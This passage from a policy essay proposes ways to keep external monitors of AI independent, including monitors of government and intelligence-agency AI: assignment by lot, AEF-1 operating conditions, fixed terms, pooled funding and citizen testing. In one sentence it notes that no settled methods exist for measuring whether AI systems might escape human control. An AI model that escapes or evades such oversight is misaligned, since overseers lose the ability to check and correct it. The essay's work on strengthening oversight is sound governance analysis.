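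Embedded assessors could also issue competing verdicts, as election observers do. An agency that can choose its monitors has a reason to invite the most lenient, and monitors have a reason to be lenient so they are invited back. METR has acknowledged that its criticism of redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic wants several evaluators to have the same access as METR, but this would be an improvement only if lenient evaluators could not displace strict ones. A court or an audit office could take the choice away from the agency by assigning monitors by lot from an approved list.

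Somebody would have to decide who gets on the list. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, and Transluce plans to use them to describe the terms of its work at OpenAI. AEF-1 is voluntary, like the Declaration, but a law could recognize an assessment as independent only if the monitor met such conditions. Governments could still fill the list with friendly monitors, so opposition parties would need a say in who is on it.

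Fixed terms would reduce the risk that monitors come to see an agency's habits as normal. In banking, for example, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, in 2009 to examine its supervision of banks before the financial crisis, and he found its examiners too deferential. American law now makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they oversaw, and it requires lead audit partners to leave a client after five years. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules make recruitment harder when experts are scarce. A five-year term followed by a one-year ban might be tolerable, but a five-year ban would probably deter many good candidates. Very short terms are also a problem, because six weeks is barely enough time to learn what to ask for.

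Pooled funding would protect monitors' independence from suppliers more than from governments. Every company that sells AI to the state could pay a share of its sales into a fund, and the fund's managers would pay the monitors, so no company could reward or punish a particular monitor. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including through funding, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But if a legislature can cut the fund each year, the monitors still depend on the majority that supports the government. A budget fixed for longer than one parliament would be safer.

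Citizen groups are more independent of an agency than embedded assessors are, because it doesn't choose them and can't threaten to withdraw access they never had, but they can't read its classified logs. They can still test publicly sold models, study who suffers from official decisions and check whether the official monitors publish what they promised. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, gives another reason to involve more people. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so an auditor has no accepted standard to check a company against. When experts have only their own judgement to go on, publishing the evidence lets others find their mistakes.

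This argument also applies to secret government systems, but Cotra's remedy mostly won't work there because a monitor cannot publish an intelligence agency's logs. The monitor could still publish its test methods, try them on comparable commercial models, and invite outsiders to find flaws in the methods. It could also give the same classified evidence to two teams with security clearances that do not see each other's work, and report how often they disagreed.
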